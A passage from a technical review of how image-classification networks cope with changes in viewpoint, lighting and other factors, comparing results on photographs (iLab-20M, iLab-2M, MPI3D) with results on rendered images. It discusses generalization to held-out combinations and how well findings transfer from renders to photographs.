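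A later experiment in the same paper does support their ranking. They trained AlexNet further on 40,000 photographs labelled with the turntable position, then on 40,000 labelled with the camera. Afterwards, a linear classifier identified the turntable position 93.75% of the time and the camera 89.20%. When they reversed the order of training, the figures were 95.30% and 77.05%. The camera was harder to identify both times, even when the network was trained on it last. This remains true after correcting for guessing, whether the test used all 8 positions and 11 cameras or only the 4 positions and 6 cameras of the earlier experiment.

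These results are compatible because the extra training changed the features. If the 2016 figures are right, turntable position was probably the harder factor to identify in AlexNet's original features, but it was the easier one after training on both factors. How hard a factor is to identify therefore depends partly on what the network has learned, and not only on the geometry of the photographs.

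In plots from the 2015 version, the convolutional features for 200 photographs of a single boat formed eight separate clusters, one for each turntable position. Any initial difficulty with position therefore probably lies in finding a pattern that holds for toys of different shapes. Borji and colleagues also trained the linear classifiers on four categories and tested them on Formula 1 cars. The classifiers were as accurate as before on lighting, but less accurate on turntable position and camera.

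None of these results measures sensitivity. Suppose a classifier computes the score for "bus" as a weighted sum of the features. If moving the lamp changes only features that have zero weight in that sum, the score stays the same, but another classifier could still use those features to identify the lighting perfectly. The 100% for lighting therefore doesn't show how often lighting makes the network misclassify a toy. The linear classifier might even have identified the lighting from the shadows on the printed sheet alone.

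### From toys to web photographs

Borji and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's features to distinguish boats, tanks, buses and trains, using photographs of toys, ImageNet photographs or both. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on toys |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ImageNet photographs | 96.48% | 55.6% |
| 2,000 toy photographs | 66.92% | 96.90% |
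| 1,000 of each | 94.42% | 93.94% |

Switching from one kind of photograph to the other caused a drop of about 41 points in one direction and 30 in the other, even though no renders were involved. When renders show one set of objects and photographs show another, a gap of this size could therefore come from the different objects and settings alone.

The researchers wrote that combining the two kinds of image hindered performance, but the combined set had only half as many images of each kind, and accuracy fell by no more than 3 points. The more informative result is that one classifier could handle both. AlexNet's features held enough information to recognize the toys, but the classifier trained on ImageNet photographs had not learned how toys look in those features. In Sarkar's terms, this is mostly a coverage failure. Training AlexNet itself further on the toys raised its accuracy on toys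 to 99.72%, but it then scored only 65.22% on ImageNet photographs.

To find out which factor is most useful to vary in toy photographs, the team trained classifiers to distinguish boats from tanks, using 275 toy photographs in which only one factor varied, and tested them on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Varying the camera gave the highest accuracy, varying the turntable position came next, and varying the light helped least. When they instead varied every factor except one, accuracy fell most when the camera was fixed.

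This ranking resembles the rendered one, in which pose mattered much more than the colour of the light. But it has other possible explanations:

- The rig has 11 cameras, 8 turntable positions and 5 lighting conditions, so the ranking may only reflect how many different pictures of a toy each factor can supply.
- The result may depend on which camera stayed fixed. If it was near the top of the arch, the training photographs showed boats and tanks from above, which is rare on the web. Varying the camera would then help by adding ordinary views.
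- Varying the light may add little because AlexNet already copes with it, or because a small lamp beside a toy looks nothing like daylight on a real tank.

If AlexNet already handles changes in lighting, its sensitivity to them is low. The other explanations don't imply anything about its sensitivity, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

### Photographs that would measure sensitivity

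A direct test would show a trained classifier the same toy while changing one condition at a time. iLab-20M has the photographs for five such comparisons.

| Factor | Reference photographs | Changed photographs | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera elevation | A camera low on the arch | Higher cameras | How much of the printed sheet is visible |
| Turn about the vertical axis | One turntable position, all lamps on | The other seven positions | The direction of the printed scene |
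| Direction of light | All four lamps on | One lamp on | Strength of the shadows, exposure |
| Background | Plain sheet | Satellite image | Clutter and helpful context together |
| Focus | Default setting | 3 steps either way | Very little |

The background comparison would not isolate the effect of clutter, which lowered accuracy in the rendered images. A satellite image adds clutter but also shows a road under the car, which could offset the clutter's effect. A researcher could separate the two effects by cutting the toys out of the plain-sheet photographs and pasting them onto unsuitable scenes. Borji and colleagues photographed every toy on plain sheets partly so that others could add digital backgrounds later.

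Low starting accuracy is a bigger obstacle. In the four-category test, the classifier trained on ImageNet photographs scored about 31 points above guessing on toys, while some losses in the rendered sweeps reached 45 points or more. Researchers could keep only the toys that a classifier recognizes in the reference condition, or they could train a new final layer on the reference photographs before changing anything, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

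Leksut, in *iLab-2M*, describes two smaller sets that would make such a test easier to run. iLab-2M has about 1.75 million images from 5 cameras and 6 turntable positions under one lighting condition, and iLab-2M-Light has about 2 million under all five lighting conditions. The lighting label in iLab-2M corresponds to a single lamp, so turning a toy also changes which side of it is lit. The images in iLab-2M-Light with all lamps on are better for measuring the effect of turning alone. Both sets use images with random crops and sizes, so position and size also vary at random.

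The results would be less precise than one would expect from the number of images. iLab-2M reserves 15% of its images for testing and uses different toys in the training and test sets. With 27 boats in the collection, the test set probably has only about four, each shown in thousands of images. An average over all 15 categories would be much more reliable than a figure for boats alone. Borji and colleagues also found that, with the same number of training images, a random selection across many toys gave higher accuracy than every available view of a few.

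### Training with the pose labels

Several later studies from Itti's laboratory used iLab-20M's labels to train better classifiers. Zhao and Itti (2016), in *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information*, trained AlexNet from scratch on ten categories, using about 655,000 photographs with all four lamps on. The network correctly classified 78.5% of photographs of toys left out of training. They then trained a version that also predicted which of the 88 poses each photograph showed. They removed the pose-predicting part before testing, so the final network had the same structure as the original. It classified 84.8% of the photographs correctly.

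Zhao, Chang and Itti (2016), in *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation*, trained the network to predict the change of pose between two photographs of the same toy. Accuracy rose from about 79% to between 81% and 84%. Leksut and colleagues found similar gains when they trained newer networks to predict the recorded conditions. ResNet's accuracy rose from 86.14% to 90.70%, and DenseNet's from 85.56% to 91.55%.

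These gains do not necessarily mean lower sensitivity to pose. Zhao and Itti averaged accuracy over all 88 poses, so their 6-point improvement could come from difficult views, from easy ones or equally from both. If accuracy rose by 6 points in every pose, sensitivity would not have changed.

Training a network on the toys first improved its recognition of real objects. When Zhao and Itti trained AlexNet on only five ImageNet photographs per category, its five highest-ranked categories included the right one 1.47% of the time. This rose to 7.74% if the network had first trained on the toys, and to 9.27% if it had also learned their poses. With 40 photographs per category, the three figures were 25.89%, 28.75% and 31.60%.

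Ge, Zhao and Itti (2020), in *Pose Augmentation*, came closer to measuring how much missing views lower accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten categories of toy, five photographed from six viewpoints and five from only two. When they tested it on new toys from all six viewpoints, it scored 52.3%. Adding either the missing real photographs or artificial ones, made by a network they had trained to change an object's pose, raised this to 59.2%. Adding further artificial views in between raised it to 61.2%.

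Adding the real photographs raised overall accuracy by 7 points, but not every category improved. Average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 57.2% in the five categories that had lacked views and fell from 64.9% to 61.1% in the other five, although it rose for boats. This may be partly because viewpoint had become a shortcut. In the incomplete training set, four of the viewpoints appeared only with boats, cars, semi-trailer trucks, tanks and vans, so a network could learn that a toy seen from one of those viewpoints was never a bus. Adding the missing photographs would remove this cue, helping buses and hurting tanks or vans. The extra photographs also made the training set about 50% larger, but enlarging the incomplete set to the same size with crops and flips left accuracy at 52.3%.

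These missing views are held-out combinations. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) and *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) used iLab-2M to study such combinations systematically.

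## Training with missing viewpoints and lights, on photographs and on renderings

Ge, Zhao and Itti compared a training set that lacked some viewpoints with one that had them all. Two other studies varied the number of missing combinations in steps, using the same procedure for photographs and renders. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used iLab-2M's photographs of toy vehicles and their own renders of cars in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, retitled *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* in their 2021 revision. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to lighting in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*.

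### The grid of categories and conditions

Both studies start from a grid with a row for each category and a column for each condition. One cell might be "bus seen from behind". Madan and colleagues then took four steps:

1. They picked one cell in every row and every column and kept all the images in those cells for testing.
2. From the remaining cells, they picked a training set with equal numbers of cells in every row and every column.
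3. They trained a network on a fixed number of images from those cells.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with more cells, and tested each new network on the same held-out cells.

Every category and every viewpoint still appears in training, so if the network fails only on the held-out combinations of the two, the cause is their absence from training. Keeping the total number of training images constant separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, because a network trained on more combinations gets fewer images of each.

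For iLab-2M, they used six categories (bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank) and six turntable positions. That makes 36 cells, of which six are held out and 30 are available for training. With 70,000 training photographs, the possible training sets include these:

| Training cells per category | Training cells in total | Share of the grid | Photographs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 5,833 |
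| 3 | 18 | 50% | 3,889 |
| 4 | 24 | 67% | 2,917 |
| 5 | 30 | 83% | 2,333 |

For this dataset, the researchers used only one of the 720 ways to hold out six cells with one in each row and column. Some cells are probably harder than others, so a different choice could have given somewhat different accuracies.

As in Ge and colleagues' incomplete training set, viewpoint can become a shortcut. With two training cells per category, each turntable position appears with only two of the six categories, and on the held-out cells this cue always suggests a wrong category. A network that relied only on this cue would score 0%, below the 17% expected from guessing. Sakai and colleagues say that missing orientations need not lead to spurious cues, but a sparse grid has both. Adding cells shows the network more combinations and also weakens the cue, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which change helped.

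### Toy vehicles and rendered cars

For the rendered half of their study, Madan and colleagues made Biased-Cars, a set of 15,000 images of five car models on city streets. The images vary in distance, camera height, car colour, lighting and clutter, and trees or pedestrians sometimes hide part of the car. The viewpoints cover only a quarter of a circle, from the front of the car to its side, in five bins of 18 degrees. Pairing each model with each bin gives a grid of 25 cells, with five held out and up to 20 used for training.

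Every network started with random weights and learned to identify both the category and the viewpoint. The main score combines the two:

combined score = √(category accuracy × viewpoint accuracy)

A network that gets 81% of categories and 49% of viewpoints right would have a combined score of 63%. On both datasets, the combined score for held-out cells rose substantially with the number of training cells. Accuracy on new images from the training cells fell somewhat, because the network had fewer examples of each combination. Category accuracy alone did not rise at every step, which the researchers attributed to the random choice of cells.

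The researchers started with the training viewpoints nearest to the held-out ones and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out cells still rose, even though the average training view became less like the test view. This is good evidence that variety itself helps, and that the gain doesn't come only from a larger training set being more likely to include views close to the missing one. Xavier Boix, one of the researchers, said in a video about the work that more training data also helped "up to a certain point".

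The team chose the size of each training set by adding images until accuracy on held-out combinations stopped improving. Biased-Cars needed 3,400 images and iLab-2M needed 70,000. The researchers think iLab-2M needed more because its images are natural. But each category in Biased-Cars is a single car model, while a category such as "plane" in iLab-2M includes many toys of different shapes. This alone could explain much of the difference, so the figures don't show that training on photographs takes twenty times as many images as training on renderings.

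The second main result is that two separate networks, one trained for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on held-out cells than a shared network, which uses the same layers for both tasks until just before the answers. This was true on both photographs and renders for all five network designs tested. Three intermediate versions of ResNet-18 shared some of their layers, and accuracy declined steadily as sharing increased.

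Two networks have more neurons than one, so the researchers also varied the layer width in the Biased-Cars experiments. Two narrow, separate networks beat a wide shared network with eight times as many neurons.

This seems to conflict with the studies from Itti's laboratory, in which learning the pose improved recognition of the same toys, but Zhao and Itti trained on every pose of every category. Madan and colleagues' shared networks also did as well as the separate ones, or slightly better, when tested on combinations that were in the training set. Sharing was a disadvantage only when combinations were missing. A plausible reason is that a shared network has to keep viewpoint information in its features, and the part that names the category can use that information as a shortcut.

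The team repeated the experiment on a second photographic dataset, UIUC 3D, with eight categories and eight viewpoints. It has only 5,400 usable images, and the training sets had about 1,700. Accuracy on held-out cells was low throughout but rose with the number of training cells, and separate networks again did better.

### Measuring selectivity and invariance

To find out what changes inside a network, Madan and colleagues looked at individual neurons, the units that each produce one number in response to an image. They averaged a neuron's activity over the images in each cell and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The neuron's preferred category is the one with the highest average activity. They then calculated three scores:

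selectivity = (average for the preferred category − average for the others) ÷ (average for the preferred category + average for the others)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialization = √(selectivity × invariance)

Here is an invented neuron in a grid with three categories and three viewpoints:

| Category | Front | Side | Rear | Average |
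|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Car | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Tank | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The preferred category is "bus". Selectivity is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, invariance is 1 − (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.5, and specialization is √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55. Exchanging rows and columns gives a viewpoint selectivity of only 0.18, so this counts as a category neuron. If it did not respond to buses seen from behind, its category selectivity would still be 0.52, but its invariance and specialization would both be 0.

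In both photographs and renders, the median specialization of neurons in the last convolutional layer rose as the researchers added training cells, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. In the rendered set, the differences were greater for invariance than for selectivity. This supports the idea that variety helps networks develop features that change little with viewpoint, in addition to weakening a shortcut.

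It is weaker evidence about what causes the higher accuracy. The grid of activity includes the held-out cells, so a neuron that stops responding to a held-out view gets a low score for the same reason that the network is likely to get the image wrong. Some correlation between the score and accuracy is therefore built in. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational and note that networks may also generalize in ways that a score for single neurons doesn't capture.

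### A robot arm and five lights

Sakai and colleagues used two photographic datasets, one rendered dataset and a set of handwritten digits in different positions. Their first photographic set, iLab-Orientations, has the same six categories and six turntable positions as before. The rendered set, CarsCG-Orientations, shows ten car models in a city park from ten directions, 36 degrees apart. It also varies the camera's height, the car's colour, the location and the time of day, and contains 45,000 images.

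For the other photographic set, the team mounted a camera on a robot arm and photographed ten household items, such as a cup and a cleaning brush. They photographed each item under five lights, in two placements, at 20 turns and from five camera angles, for a total of 10,000 photographs. They called this collection DAISO-10. The lighting experiment, MiscGoods-Illuminations, used five of the items: a stuffed dolphin, a stuffed whale, a metal basket, an artificial plant and a cup. One lighting condition used the ceiling lights, and the other four used a spotlight 23 centimetres in front of the object, set to white, red, green or blue.

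| | iLab-Orientations | CarsCG-Orientations | MiscGoods-Illuminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of image | Photographs | Renders | Photographs |
| Factor | Viewpoint | Viewpoint | Lighting |
| Grid | 6 × 6 | 10 × 10 | 5 × 5 |
| Training images | 18,000 | 3,400 | 800 |
| Test images, training cells | 8,000 | 450 | 200 |
| Test images, unseen cells | 8,000 | 800 | 400 |
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
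| Training cells per category (low, medium, high diversity) | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 3, 4 |

Unlike the earlier study, this one tested each network on every cell left out of its training set. For iLab-Orientations, there were 24 such cells at low diversity and six at high diversity. The researchers chose a new random set of cells for each of five trials, so the results depend less on any one selection.

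ResNet-18 networks usually scored over 80% on new images from the training cells. At low diversity, their accuracy on unseen cells was 20 to 70 points lower according to the paper's main text, but 40 to almost 80 points lower according to a caption. At medium diversity, it was 10 to 50 points lower. These ranges also cover the handwritten digits. At high diversity, losses of more than 10 points remained on the rendered cars and the photographed household items, but not on the toy vehicles, so the remaining losses were not limited to either renderings or photographs.

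The result for household items suggests that lighting has a larger effect than the rendered sweeps found. Changing the colour of the light lowered the scores of Ibrahim and colleagues' models by only 2 or 3 points on average. The network here lost over 10 points under an unseen light, even after training on each object under the other four. But Ibrahim and colleagues began with pretrained models, while this network was trained on only 800 images and had no earlier exposure to colour variation. The lights were also strong and close, and switching from the ceiling lights to the spotlight changed the light's direction as well as its colour.

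### Three ways to reduce the loss

Sakai and colleagues first tried late stopping, which means training for 1,000 passes through the data even though accuracy on the training cells levels off within 100. On the household items at medium diversity, accuracy on unseen cells kept improving long after that point. Late stopping at high diversity produced the largest gain of any method, 22.2 points.

The second method was to adjust batch normalization, a step that rescales the activity in a layer. It keeps a running average of that activity, which the network uses during testing:

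new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × average for the current batch

The researchers found the default β of 0.99 too high in almost all their experiments. The size of the training set may be one reason. The network processed the 800 photographs of household items in batches of 32, so one pass took 25 steps. With β at 0.99, activity from before a pass still makes up 78% (0.99²⁵) of the running average when the pass ends, compared with 7% when β is 0.9. A lower β therefore keeps the average closer to the network's current behaviour.

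The third method, an invariance loss, penalizes a network for responding differently to two images of the same category. If g(x) is the list of activities in a late layer for image x, and x′ is another image from that category, the training objective becomes:

total loss = classification loss + λ × the distance between g(x) and g(x′)

The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. At medium diversity, this method raised accuracy on unseen lighting combinations by about 20 points.

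All three methods improved accuracy at almost every level of diversity on the rendered cars and the household items. Gains on the toy vehicles were smaller, although all three methods helped at high diversity. Late stopping and the invariance loss each gave the best result in some experiments, while adjusting batch normalization never did. The researchers also compared the best single method with using all three at once:

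| Levels of diversity, out of three, at which… | iLab-Orientations | CarsCG-Orientations | MiscGoods-Illuminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best single method beat ordinary training | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| all three together beat ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the best single method beat all three together | 2 | 3 | 1 |

These gains are probably larger than they would be in practice. The researchers chose the settings for each method, and for ordinary training, by their accuracy on unseen cells in a separate trial. Someone whose data lacked those combinations would have no images for making that choice.

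The study also gives a better test of the neuron scores. Across all the datasets, methods and levels of diversity, a score combining selectivity and invariance correlated at 0.891 with accuracy on unseen cells. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 26 cases where a method raised this score, and in 6 of the 10 where it did not. Greater invariance is therefore a good sign, but other changes can also improve accuracy.

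### What the photographs and renders agree on

Results on photographs and renderings agree well in direction. Training on more combinations improved accuracy on the combinations left out of training for toy vehicles, rendered cars and household items, and in the small UIUC 3D dataset. Separate networks did better than shared ones on both photographs and renderings.

The photographs and renders also agree to some extent on how designs rank. On both the iLab-2M photographs and the Biased-Cars renders, ResNet-18 did best with no shared layers and worse with each increase in sharing, so a researcher with only the renders would have picked the best level of sharing for the photographs. The results for combining training methods agree less well, since using all three together usually helped on the household items but not on the rendered cars.

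Neither study can establish that the effects are the same size on photographs and renders, because the datasets differ in too many other ways. The photographs show toys or household items, while the renders show full-sized cars. In the second study, the toy photographs are also much smaller than the renders, and the networks trained on over five times as many photographs as renders. "Low diversity" covers a third of the grid for the toys but a fifth for the cars. A larger loss on the cars could come from any of these differences or from rendering.

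Neither study tests the lighting result on renderings. Biased-Cars and CarsCG vary the light only to add variety, while the grid tests viewpoint. Rendering the five household items under the same five lights would allow a direct comparison with the photographs.

The agreement supports the claim that a network can use what it learns from some pairings of category and viewpoint to recognize others, and that it does this better when training covers more pairings. This qualifies Alcorn and colleagues' finding that training on strange poses of 30 objects helped little with seven others. The two results are compatible, because their training set had very few objects per category and included overturned poses, but the photographs show that a network can transfer what it learns about views between categories under easier conditions.

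These experiments suggest a possible reason why a deployed model might fail on, for example, buses seen from behind, but they can't predict how often it will fail. Users of such a model rarely know which combinations its training data lacked. The networks in both studies were also trained from scratch and chose between ten or fewer categories.

### Later tests with pretrained networks

Pretraining could make missing combinations matter less, because the network has already learned from many other images. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, tested networks pretrained on ImageNet, again with both renders and iLab photographs. They divided each factor into five sets of conditions, trained on one to four of the sets with a fixed number of images, and tested on the fifth. This test is harder in one respect, because the further training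 omits the test conditions for every category, not just one.

The rendered images show furniture and other indoor objects in 1,288 reconstructed rooms. ResNet-18's accuracy on the unseen conditions was as follows:

| Factor | Renders, one training set to four | Toy photographs, one training set to four |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 63% to 73% | 46% to 75% |
| Lighting | 85% to 94% | 93% to 100% |
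| Surface material | 64% to 89% | 36% to 96% |

With four training sets, lighting was the easiest factor and viewpoint the hardest on both the photographs and the renders. Variety in training also helped most when it was in the factor being tested, so training under many lights was a poor substitute for training from many viewpoints. However, extra variety in viewpoint added 29 points on the photographs and only 10 on the renders.

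Only the viewpoint row compares renders with unaltered photographs. The team simulated new lighting on the toys by changing the white balance, which alters an image's colours but can't move a shadow, and simulated new materials by changing the image's style with software. The 100% for lighting is therefore weak evidence about real lamps. The exact gains on renders are also uncertain. The paper gives 85%, 64% and 63% as the results of training on one set of conditions, but the same three figures appear in a table for networks that supposedly trained on four, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

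These renders came close to allowing a matched comparison, because they reconstruct real rooms that were also filmed, with the same layout and camera settings. Madan, Li and colleagues instead used 350 frames of the video to test networks trained only on renders, without pretraining. A network that also processed the object's surroundings scored 69%, compared with 51% for the best alternative method. This shows that learning from renders can carry over to photographs, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to viewpoint in the two media.

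Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied larger pretrained models with a similar grid, using only synthetic images. When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with three values per factor and one combination per value, its accuracy was 60 to 80 points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images. This is an extreme case, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, more images of red squares can't teach a network to tell colour from shape. The experiment shows that extra images can't make up for missing combinations in this case, but they may still help when the training set covers more of the grid.

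They also worked out how a network could succeed with few combinations. Suppose its features for an image are simply the features of the category plus those of the viewpoint. Then:

features(bus, rear) = features(bus, front) + features(car, rear) − features(car, front)

The three images on the right are enough to predict the features of the missing combination. Uselis and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others if the features are sufficiently distinct. In networks they trained from scratch, features came close to this pattern only when training covered more than about three-quarters of the combinations.

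To see whether pretraining provides such features, they kept ImageNet, DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP models fixed and trained small classifiers on their outputs. All the models did better on unseen combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still improved when the small classifiers were trained on more combinations. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar benefit from variety in CLIP's own training, though it varied image styles, such as sketches and clip art. Neither study tested missing viewpoints or lights in photographs. Researchers could run such a test on the iLab grid by training the same small classifiers on DINOv2's or CLIP's features for the toys and holding out the same six cells.

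## MPI3D, one robot scene photographed and rendered twice

The photographs and renders in MPI3D show the same objects in the same scene, unlike those in the studies of missing combinations. Waleed Gondal and colleagues introduced the dataset in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They varied seven factors in their robot arm's cage, photographed every combination, and then rendered each one both realistically and in a simplified "toy" style.

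### The seven factors

| Factor | Values | Number of values | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | Red, green, blue, white, olive, brown | 6 | Object |
| Object shape | Cylinder, hexagonal prism, cube, sphere, pyramid, cone | 6 | Object |
| Object size | About 45 or 65 mm across | 2 | Object |
| Camera height | Three fixed cameras | 3 | Viewpoint |
| Background colour | Sea green, salmon, purple | 3 | Background |
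| Arm, vertical axis | 180 degrees in equal steps | 40 | Object rotation and position |
| Arm, horizontal axis | 180 degrees in equal steps | 40 | Object rotation and position |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives the size of each version:

6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 images

Camera height is the only factor that changes the viewpoint and nothing else. Moving the arm along either of its two axes turns the object but also shifts it to another part of the picture, so a loss of accuracy could come from the turn or the shift. The background is a turntable that shows one colour at a time, with no clutter and no clues about the object. Three lamps light the cage evenly in every image, so MPI3D can't be used to test any finding about lighting.

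The team made the renders from the design files they had used to build the cage and print the objects. For the realistic version, they adjusted the surfaces by hand to match reference photographs and simulated the paths of light from three rectangular lamps. The results are almost indistinguishable from the photographs, though small differences are visible at full resolution, such as a crack in the real floor.

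### Why the match matters

A study by Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, shows how easily unmatched datasets can mislead. They trained 17 kinds of model to estimate the factors in an image, then tested them on combinations left out of training. Their score is:

score = 100 × (1 − mean squared error ÷ variance of the factor)

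A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always answers with the average scores 0. A ResNet-50 scored 26.3 on the MPI3D photographs and 23.4 on MPI3D's toy renders, but 100 on Shapes3D, a rendered set of plain solids in a coloured room. Because the network did no better on the toy renders than on the photographs, the use of photographs doesn't explain the gap between MPI3D and Shapes3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that MPI3D's scene is harder, partly because rotation in three dimensions hides parts of the object.

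MPI3D also avoids a weakness of 3DB, whose researchers chose which scenes to rebuild based on whether a classifier had failed on them. Since MPI3D includes every combination, a researcher can measure sensitivity to camera height on renders and photographs of the same set of scenes. Any difference between the two must come from the rendering or from chance in training.

### Measuring disentanglement

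Gondal and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, not classifiers, on images without labels. These networks compress each image into a short code, here ten numbers, and then rebuild the image from it. A code is disentangled if separate numbers track separate factors, so that, for example, only one number changes with camera height.

One score for this is the Mutual Information Gap. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor:

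gap = (information from the best number − information from the second best) ÷ total uncertainty about the factor

The score is the average gap across all factors. If the three camera heights are equally common, the uncertainty about height is 1.58 bits. If one number in the code provides 1.2 bits about the height and the next best provides 0.4, the gap is 0.8 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.5. If the two best numbers provide equal amounts of information, the gap is 0, even if together they determine the height exactly.

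A high score therefore means the code is well organized, but a classifier using it could still be inaccurate or sensitive to viewpoint. MPI3D's main results are about how well such codes transfer between renders and photographs, so they bear only indirectly on the claims based on the rendered sweeps.

### The choice of settings carried over

The team trained six methods with five settings and three random starts on each version, 270 models in all. The models rebuilt the photographs worst, the realistic renders better and the toy renders best, but the methods' relative performance was similar on all three. Disentanglement scores varied so much with the settings and random starts that the researchers drew no firm conclusion about which method was best.

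They then tested whether renders could help someone choose a method and its settings for use on photographs. They picked the combination that did best on renders, trained both it and a randomly chosen combination on photographs, and compared the results. If the renders were no help, the picked combination would win half the time. It won 72% of the time with the realistic renders and 78% with the toy ones.

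This is good evidence that the ordering carries over to some extent. It's much weaker evidence that toy renders are the better guide, because the comparison involved only 30 combinations of method and setting. Beating a random choice is also a low bar. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) reports scores for one method at four values of β, a setting that controls how strongly training penalizes the code for departing from a simple standard distribution:

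| β | Mutual Information Gap, toy renders | Mutual Information Gap, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The two lower values did better on both versions, so a researcher using only the renders would have ruled out the poor settings. But they would also have chosen 1 over 2, although 2 scored over three times as high on photographs. With one score per setting, this reversal could easily be chance.

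### The trained models did not

When Gondal and colleagues applied models trained on renders directly to photographs, disentanglement fell well below what models trained on photographs achieved. Models trained on toy renders failed completely to reconstruct the photographs. Those trained on realistic renders almost always reproduced the right background, arm position and camera height, but often got the object wrong, which is the most serious error for recognition. The researchers argue that the models learn less about the object because it takes up little of the picture, while changes of camera or background alter many pixels.

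*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) confirms the pattern with a newer method, DEAR, which also uses about 100 labelled images. On a different disentanglement score, with a maximum of 1, DEAR reached 0.95 when trained and tested on simulated images and 0.96 when trained and tested on photographs, so the photographs were no harder in themselves. It scored 0.49 when trained on simulated images and tested on photographs, and 0.56 the other way round. An older method, TCVAE, scored 0.58 when trained and tested on the same kind of image and about 0.35 when the two differed. DEAR scored higher than TCVAE in all four tests, even though switching image type between training and testing cut its score by roughly half.

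The loss depends heavily on the quality of the rendering. *DARE-GRAM* (2023) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on one version of MPI3D to estimate the arm's two angles, then tested it on the others. The paper scaled each angle to run from 0 to 1 and added the two average errors. Always guessing the midpoint would give a total error of about 0.5.

| Trained on | Error on photographs | Error on realistic renders | Error on toy renders |
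|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Realistic renders | 0.19 | – | 0.45 |
| Toy renders | 0.51 | 0.50 | – |

An error of 0.19 is about 17 degrees per joint, whereas the network trained on toy renders did no better than always guessing the midpoint. It did just as badly on the realistic renders as on the photographs. For this purpose, then, the toy renders differed more from the realistic ones than the realistic ones did from photographs. A figure for "the rendering gap" would mean little without a description of the renderer.

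The top row matters most for rendered sweeps, which also test a network trained on photographs on renders. In that row, simplified graphics alone made the network nearly useless. This probably overstates the danger for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because estimating an angle is more delicate than naming an object, and further training on a single scene may have tied the network to details of those photographs. The result still shows that a sweep's renderer needs to be checked. The paper's own method reduces the gap without labels for the new images by aligning the network's features across the two versions. When the labelled images were toy renders and the new images were photographs, it cut the error from 0.51 to 0.24.

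These results also explain how toy renders could be useful for choosing settings but useless for training. A ranking made on renders holds for photographs as long as whatever helps a method on renders also helps it on photographs, but training on renders also requires their pixels to look like those of photographs.

### Leaving out factor values

Schott and colleagues' experiments come closest to a matched version of the tests with held-out categories and viewpoints. They left out training images in three ways. In composition, every value appeared in training but some combinations did not. In interpolation, they removed values from the middle of a range, such as the middle camera height. In extrapolation, they removed values at the end of a range. They ran all 17 models on both the photographs and the toy renders and found no significant difference overall. A selection of the scores shows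 the pattern:

| Model | Composition, photographs / toy | Interpolation, photographs / toy | Extrapolation, photographs / toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 34.7 / 23.0 | 26.3 / 18.0 | 18.3 / −26.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3 / 23.4 | 29.4 / 40.3 | 22.0 / 14.9 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 23.8 / 27.7 | 43.6 / 48.7 | 54.1 / 11.2 |
| DenseNet | 44.0 / 33.2 | 54.6 / 51.4 | 7.0 / 4.0 |
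| DenseNet, pretrained on ImageNet-1k | 49.0 / 41.8 | 72.2 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 34.3 |

Across all 17 models, the scores on photographs and toy renders have a rank correlation of 0.89 for composition, 0.96 for interpolation and 0.81 for extrapolation. This is the best evidence so far that photographs and renders rank models similarly, since the scene, the factors and the training procedure were the same. ResNet-50's scores also fell on both versions, from about 100 when its training images were a random sample to far less when they lacked some combinations or values of the factors.

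The exception is important because most classifiers in use are pretrained. Pretraining ResNet-50 on the large ImageNet-21k dataset raised its extrapolation score from 22.0 to 54.1 on photographs but had no measurable effect on the toy renders, where results varied widely between runs. A larger ResNet showed the same contrast. Features learned from photographs may suit other photographs better than they suit crude graphics. Someone who had only the toy renders would have concluded that this kind of pretraining doesn't help. But DenseNet's smaller pretraining helped on both, so the contrast isn't general.

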